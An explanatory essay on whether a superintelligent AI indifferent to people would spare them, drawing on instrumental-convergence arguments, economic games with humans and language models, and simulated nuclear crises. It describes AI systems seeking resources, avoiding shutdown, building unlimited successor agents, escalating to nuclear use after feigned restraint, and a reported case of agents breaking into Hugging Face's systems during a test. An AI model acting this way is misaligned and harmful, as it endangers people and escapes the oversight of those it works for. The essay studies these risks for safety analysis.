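An agent can have near-absolute power without killing everyone else. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza, each of whom would go along with any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza at the same time. He expects power to be at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves open exactly when seeking power would mean disempowering others.

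### Is there any convergence on restraint?

Gallow and Tarsney weaken the claim that almost every AI would try to seize Earth, but they don't support the claim that almost every AI would leave it alone, because if we can't predict what a random AI would do, we can't predict that it would be peaceful. Gallow proves that when an AI with random goals has *n* options whose consequences it can tell apart, it chooses each with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. If its options are to leave people alone, rule them or destroy them, each has at least a 25% chance. That figure assumes we know nothing about what the AI wants, so it isn't a forecast.

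A bias towards keeping options open might delay an attack, but it would protect people only until the AI had decided what to do with Earth. The need for people to run the power grid would also restrain AIs with very different goals, but only while that need lasted.

### Five kinds of goal

An AI with a goal that has no limit, such as making as many paperclips as possible, has the weakest reason for restraint, because each extra kilogram of metal is worth as much to it as the last.

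A goal that the AI can fully achieve is more promising. Bostrom considers an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep gathering resources so it can keep rechecking its count. But he notes that this would happen only if gathering the extra resources had no relevant downside for the AI. Suppose it is already 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. More checking could gain it at most a millionth of the goal's value. If seizing Earth carried even a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying its paperclips, it would do better to leave people alone.

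This AI could still see people as a threat. If it thought there was a 1% chance that someone would melt down its paperclips, removing that threat could be worth 10,000 times as much as removing its doubts about the count. It might hide the paperclips instead, but only if that were safer than fighting. An AI whose goal can be fully met gains much less from resources, but not necessarily less from security.

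An impatient goal favours restraint mainly while the AI is weak. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Taking over the world would delay the milk. An impatient AI that was already powerful would be more dangerous, as in Thompson's model.

Impatience also doesn't reliably stop an AI from expanding. Bostrom points out that an AI that gives less weight to the distant future also gives less weight to the resources it will have to use then. Suppose its yearly discount factor is 0.9 and a probe returns five times the resources used to send it. If the return takes ten years, at launch the AI values it at 1.7 times the resources used, so the probe is worth sending this year or a century from now. If the return takes 20 years, the AI values it at only 0.6 times the resources used and never sends the probe. So impatience makes an AI favour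 projects that return resources quickly, and Earth's resources are the closest ones available.

If an AI had a goal about Earth, whether it spared people would depend on the goal. An AI that wanted to keep Earth exactly as it is might protect people until they tried to change something. One that wanted to restore the planet's ancient forests might remove them, as might one that wanted to turn Earth into a tetrahedron, another of Gallow's examples. Bostrom adds that an AI that cared only about its home planet would still have reason to gather resources from the rest of the universe, which it could use to defend the planet and to build computers to work out how best to use it. Such an AI wouldn't leave Earth alone just because it had plenty of resources elsewhere, since Earth is the place it would want to shape.

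A mixture of many values is perhaps the most realistic case, and it makes both unlimited growth and some concern for people more likely. Suppose an AI has 20 separate values, each with a 10% chance of being a desire for unlimited growth. There is an 88% chance that it has at least one such desire, which alone could lead it to keep expanding. If each value also had a 2% chance of including some concern for people, there would be a 33% chance that at least one did. That concern might save humanity, depending on how much weight the AI gave it, but the AI would no longer be indifferent to people. If none of the values concerned people, most of them would probably still compete for the same land and energy.

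So the clearest case for restraint comes from a goal that the AI can fully achieve and that people don't threaten. Since many other goals are possible, intelligence alone wouldn't lead every AI to choose restraint.

### An AI that is content with enough

The AI with 32 paperclips is still a maximiser, because it tries to make its chance of success as high as possible. The economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could instead accept any plan that was good enough, which he called satisficing. A satisficer that was 99% sure it had 32 paperclips could stop checking.

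Yudkowsky objects that a satisficer, an agent content with "enough", may still build an agent that is not. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make the same point, noting that building a powerful agent to pursue the goal is a sure way to meet the target. Suppose the satisficer will accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. Bending the wire itself has a 99.5% chance, and building a second AI that makes paperclips without limit has a 99.9% chance. Both plans pass, so the satisficer has no reason to reject the second plan, though it has no reason to prefer it either. The second AI would endanger people even though the first had a very limited goal.

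This objection shows that satisficing doesn't guarantee restraint, but not that satisficers would usually build maximisers. An agent that considered simple plans first would probably just bend the wire. But then people's safety would depend on the order in which it considered its plans, and that could change if the task became harder or an unlimited helper became easy to build.

Designers could also limit an AI as Turner proposes, by rewarding it for its task but penalising it for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. In small simulated worlds, this made agents more cautious, even when the other tasks were chosen at random. A superintelligence with a similar penalty might avoid taking over Earth, but designers would have to make sure the penalty also covered any AIs it built. Intelligence alone wouldn't lead an AI to adopt this limit, so its restraint would depend on people having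 built it in.

### Could intelligence change the goals themselves?

This all assumes that an AI can be very intelligent and still pursue a goal as pointless as making paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that this assumption is wrong for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Living things evolved values because they have to keep themselves alive. A language model has no such need and gets its goals from its users, so Heylighen thinks it lacks any drive to survive, dominate or compete for resources. It also absorbs human values from its training text, and these values help it work out what is relevant.

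He adds that an intelligence without such values would run into the frame problem. The real world has far too many possible outcomes for any computer to evaluate, so he thinks no machine could calculate how well each plan served a realistic goal. He concludes that this rules out the kind of convergence Bostrom describes.

The frame problem is a good reason to doubt that any AI could be a perfect maximiser, but an AI could be dangerous without being one. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that exact maximisation is impossible in practice, but still expect a powerful AI that approximated it to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

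An AI also doesn't need an evolved drive to have a reason to avoid being switched off. A task from a user is enough if a shutdown would leave the task unfinished. Heylighen may be right that language models absorb human values, and an AI that acted on those values might well spare people. But it would do so because it placed some value on their lives, not because sparing them served an unrelated goal.

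An indifferent AI could have an instrumental reason to change its own goals. It would normally protect them, because a paperclip maximiser that stopped wanting paperclips would make fewer. But Bostrom notes that an agent might lose valuable deals if nobody trusted it to keep its promises. It could solve this by making promise-keeping one of its final goals and letting others check that it had done so. If people could verify such a change in an AI, they might be able to trust its promises. But a superintelligence that no longer needed human cooperation would not have this reason to change its goals.

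The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think a general intelligence would do more than protect its goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), they argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that an AI could outsmart humanity at everything requires general intelligence, which in people includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal requires only instrumental intelligence, the skill of achieving a given goal. If the AI has general intelligence, they argue, we can't assume that it would keep making paperclips without asking whether it should.

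In *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017), the philosopher Steve Petersen argues that designers couldn't write complex goals directly into an AI, so it would have to learn them, which would require reasoning about what its goals should be. It would try to make these goals coherent with one another and with those of its past and future selves. Petersen thinks a superintelligence would see especially clearly that there is no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents. It might therefore take their goals into account too, which would amount to reasoning ethically.

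The mathematician Olle Häggström defended the usual case for AI catastrophe in a 2021 reply to Müller and Cannon. An AI that can examine its goals may still decide to keep them. If a paperclip maximiser asks whether it should want something else, it will predict that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips, which by its own standards is a reason not to change. It would need some other standard to reject paperclips, and being able to ask the question doesn't give it one. Similarly, parents who learn that their love for their children came from evolution rarely decide to give it up.

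An AI could also take over without questioning its goals. Skill at planning, engineering and persuasion could be enough, and all of these count as instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon can define general intelligence to include reflection on goals, but a machine that doesn't reflect on its goals could still be better than people at everything needed to defeat them.

Petersen's argument could provide another standard, but only if the AI wants its goals to be coherent with those of other agents. A paperclip maximiser could understand that people have goals too, and use that knowledge only to predict their behaviour.

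Both proposals therefore go beyond instrumental reasoning, which can't determine which final goals an agent should have. If Müller and Cannon or Petersen are right, some superintelligences might spare people because reflection had led them to care. Even then, humanity's survival would depend on what they came to care about. An AI that weighed everyone's goals impartially might decide that Earth's resources would do more good for trillions of digital minds than for 8 billion people.

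## What do history, experiments and present AI systems show?

No superintelligence exists to observe, but similar cases offer some evidence of how one might treat people. People have had great power over other species for thousands of years. Economists have used games to test whether more intelligent people are better at cooperating, and researchers have recently run the same kinds of games with AI models.

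### How people treat other species

One argument for optimism is that powerful creatures with different aims rarely wipe each other out. Some benefit from each other. People could exterminate bees, but they protect them because bees pollinate crops. Ethiopian wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents there. Others avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do, and most ignore each other. Supporters see no reason why a more capable AI would break this pattern. It could kill people more easily than any animal kills its rivals, but it could also avoid them or work with them more easily.

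Greater power makes all these options easier, but it also removes one of the main reasons for choosing peace. Criminal gangs often divide up territory instead of fighting, because even a weaker gang can do a lot of damage. As the bargaining model predicts, a side that no longer fears such damage has less reason to compromise.

Counting peaceful relationships is also misleading, because most species have nothing that people want. Species that live on useful land do much worse. The Xerces blue butterfly lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco. Nobody set out to kill it, but the growing city covered most of the dunes with streets and houses, and the butterfly was extinct by the early 1940s. Habitat loss threatens far more land species than deliberate extermination does. An indifferent AI that covered farmland with solar panels would endanger people in the same way.

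People sometimes exterminate a threat on purpose, too. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the 20th century, so health workers vaccinated people around the world until the virus stopped spreading. Two laboratories still keep samples. An AI that saw humanity as a threat might likewise kill almost everyone and keep a few people to study.

The peaceful examples mostly come from species that are still alive, which makes the record look better than it is. People can see that they live alongside bees, but they easily forget the moa, a giant flightless bird that died out within about two centuries of humans reaching New Zealand.

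Supporters of the argument also count domestication as a good outcome, since a pet cat no longer has to find its own food. But domestication can help a species survive while leaving its members no freedom. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, and most of them live in crowded sheds or cages until slaughter.

### Estimating the odds from past cases

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff counts past cases more systematically to get a starting estimate of the danger from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across most kinds of mental work. He collects "reference classes", groups of past events that resemble the arrival of such an AI, and asks how often they turned out badly. The table gives some of his results for effects over 50 years.

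| Reference class | What he measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| A much more intelligent species appears | Share of resources it takes over | Almost 0–50% | 6.0% |
| Someone invents a threatening technology | Chance of human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |
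| Governments and companies | Share of resources they control | 4.7–50% | 20% |

His estimate of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes, with averages from about 0.03% to 4%. His estimate of AGI's expected share of the resources that people now control ranges from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These figures suggest that people are more likely to lose control to AI than to die out, but they are hard to compare because one is a probability and the other is a share. For example, if AIs ended up with 20% of the world's resources, it would not follow that the chance of a takeover had been 20%.

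The low extinction figures are weak evidence about an indifferent AI. They cover superhuman AI in general, including AIs that people manage to align. Several of the classes also involve no decision to spare anyone, such as asteroid impacts, where there is no agent that could use people's farmland.

The closest comparison is the appearance of a more intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff writes that the more we rely on this comparison, the more worried we should be. The 6.7% average for this comparison covers a wide range of cases, including the large animals that died out soon after people arrived in a region. Humanity would resemble those animals in some ways, since people occupy land that an AI could use and might endanger it. But people can negotiate, hide and fight back in ways that no animal could.

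The estimate for inventions shows why a record without extinctions is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Its lowest figure implies a list of 81 threatening inventions, none of which killed everyone. To avoid concluding that the risk is zero, Freitas-Groff uses a formula that in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record, which gives 0.5/82, or a 0.61% risk per invention. But if each invention had carried a 5.5% risk, humanity would still have had a 1% chance of surviving all 81.

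Any such list will also show no human extinction because of a selection effect. If one of those inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be left to make the list.

Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough, and some caution about the numbers is warranted. For example, his average for the share of the economy that AI might automate is 30.5%, which is below the smallest estimate in that class.

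### Do more intelligent people cooperate more?

*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) tested this in experiments with 792 people, most of whom played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12.

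In the main experiment, students took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play. The researchers had sorted them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups without telling them how. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again. When a game ended, everyone got a new partner, and this went on for 45 minutes.

The higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the higher-scoring groups were cooperating 80–90% of the time, while the lower-scoring groups remained at about 40%. Much of the difference arose because lower-scoring players more often defected right after a round in which both players had cooperated, gaining 2 points immediately but losing more later. In another game, where breaking a successful pattern brought no immediate gain, the two groups did equally well.

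When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session, so the more intelligent players were not simply nicer. The payoffs help to explain this. If every partner either always defects or cooperates until the other player defects, then with a 75% chance of another round, a player does better by cooperating at first if more than about 16% of partners are willing to cooperate. With a 50% chance, the threshold rises to 38%.

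These results support the idea that intelligence helps people see the long-term benefits of cooperation. But every player in the experiment could punish a partner who defected, and players in both groups nearly always did. A powerless humanity couldn't punish a superintelligent AI for defecting.

Suppose the payoffs are the same, but one player has to cooperate in every round, whatever the other does. The other player then earns 50 points a round by defecting and only 48 by cooperating, however long the game lasts. A player who cared only about their own points, no matter how intelligent, would defect every time, cutting their partner's earnings from 48 to 12 to gain 2 extra points.

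When Proto and colleagues mixed players with higher and lower intelligence scores, cooperation rose among both groups, and their earnings moved closer together over time. The more intelligent players did not seem to exploit the others, but no player knew who had scored higher.

*Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which students in Germany played the same prisoner's dilemma. In half of the sessions, players saw their own test score and their partner's approximate score. This reduced the odds that the higher scorer in a pair would start by cooperating by almost 80%, or about 12.5 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the gap in scores was larger. Lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less in the first round of each game, while higher scorers' earnings did not change significantly. Higher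 scorers probably mistrusted their partners, and may have doubted that they would understand why cooperation was worthwhile.

Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game in which two players earn something only if they coordinate, but each prefers a different outcome. In one version, the player who got their way earned 48 points and the other earned 25. Players who could see that they had the higher score insisted on their own preference more often. In a second version, the player who gave way earned only 12, and seeing the scores no longer disrupted coordination much. The researchers suspect that higher scorers expected more resistance when their partners had more to lose. If so, they held back because their partners could refuse, and people might not be able to refuse a superintelligence.

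All the players were students whose test scores differed by a few points. The gap between a person and a superintelligence would be far larger, and nobody knows whether the same patterns would hold.

### The same games with AI models

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether AI models that reason more also cooperate more. They compared four models from different companies with those companies' reasoning versions, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. They ran each game 100 times.

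In their public goods game, each of four players has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a shared pot. The researchers double the pot and divide it equally. If everyone contributes all their points, each player ends up with 200. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, so each player does better by keeping their own points and sharing what the others put in.

The table also includes a prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of 100 points to give a partner who has no say.

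| Model | Average share given in the dictator game | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
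| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version cooperated less in every pair. The two versions in a pair may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step before choosing. With 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also caused a large drop. But Claude's cooperation changed very little when its extended thinking was on, so reasoning doesn't always make a model much less cooperative.

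The collective loss was clearer in repeated play. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on.

Of the three games, the dictator game is closest to the situation of an AI with power over people, because the partner can't punish or reward the player. A player that cared only about its own points would give nothing, yet even the reasoning models gave away between 28% and 42% on average. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that these models have picked up some habit of fairness, but it also makes them poor stand-ins for an indifferent AI. The points were also imaginary, so we can't tell how much a model would give up if the resources were real.

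*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar but less clear-cut pattern in a longer game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every copy had 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each round, the copies could also join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as people in an earlier experiment. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average and free-rode in 69% of its choices, meaning it contributed 5 tokens or fewer. None of the four ordinary models ever free-rode.

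But when the researchers increased the reasoning effort of another model, o3-mini, its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6. The share of free-riders fell from 7% to zero, then rose to 30%. The highest setting had only one run, so its results may be due to chance.

The models may also have been repeating what they had read. Their training text includes a great deal of economics, and in the textbook analysis of a public goods game, a self-interested player contributes nothing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models whose cooperation collapsed were more likely to justify their choices with game theory. A model that gives the textbook answer isn't necessarily selfish in other situations.

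How much a model cooperates also depends on the game and its setup. DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points in the dictator game but cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. The o1 model contributed more often when it started with more points. But when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the rules and wording, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still mostly didn't.

The models in both studies date from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. None was close to superintelligent. The results are good evidence against the idea that better reasoning automatically makes an AI more cooperative, but we can't infer from them how a far more capable AI would behave.

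### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

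Eight of the options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Claude used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation escalated its actual choices, a final nuclear warning in one game and a smaller nuclear attack in the other.

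Each side could destroy the other, so these games resemble a conflict between people and an AI of similar strength more than one between people and a superintelligence. The risk of retaliation was not enough to make the models compromise, and threats led the other side to escalate more often than to back down. The same could happen while an AI and humanity are closely matched.

Deadlines had a large effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was cautious, used nuclear weapons only 17% of the time, and lost every game. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75%. Payne notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so other details may have contributed. But the change fits the earlier concern that an AI that expects people to replace it soon might accept a dangerous gamble.

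In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack just before the deadline. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected an all-out conventional effort but not a nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 may not have planned this from the start, but its earlier restraint was a poor guide to what it would do when the situation changed. People who relied on an AI's peaceful record could misjudge it in the same way.

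No real people were at risk in these games. The models were playing national leaders in a contest that one side had to win. They had learned from human writing about strategy and war, and its stories and histories of nuclear crises may have influenced their choices more than any goals of their own. Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that they treat any concession as a disaster for their reputation. His results can't show which explanation is right.

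### Goals that nobody assigned

The argument that an AI would seize resources depends on whether it will adopt intermediate goals that nobody gave it. The economic games offer a small hint that it might. Li and Shirado never told the models to maximize their points, but in one trial, when GPT-4o broke the decision into steps, the last step included ensuring its own self-interest. It may simply have inferred from the points that the goal was to win them.

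Tests in which models can act on computers are more informative because extra steps have real consequences. The o1 hacking test described earlier is one example. A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

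The agents did not have to be hostile to Hugging Face to misuse its computers, just as an indifferent AI would not have to be hostile to people to harm them. But these agents were already working on hacking tasks, so breaking into another system was close to what their developers had asked them to do. The evidence for instrumental convergence would be stronger if agents with harmless tasks, such as sorting files, regularly tried to gain resources or avoid being switched off.
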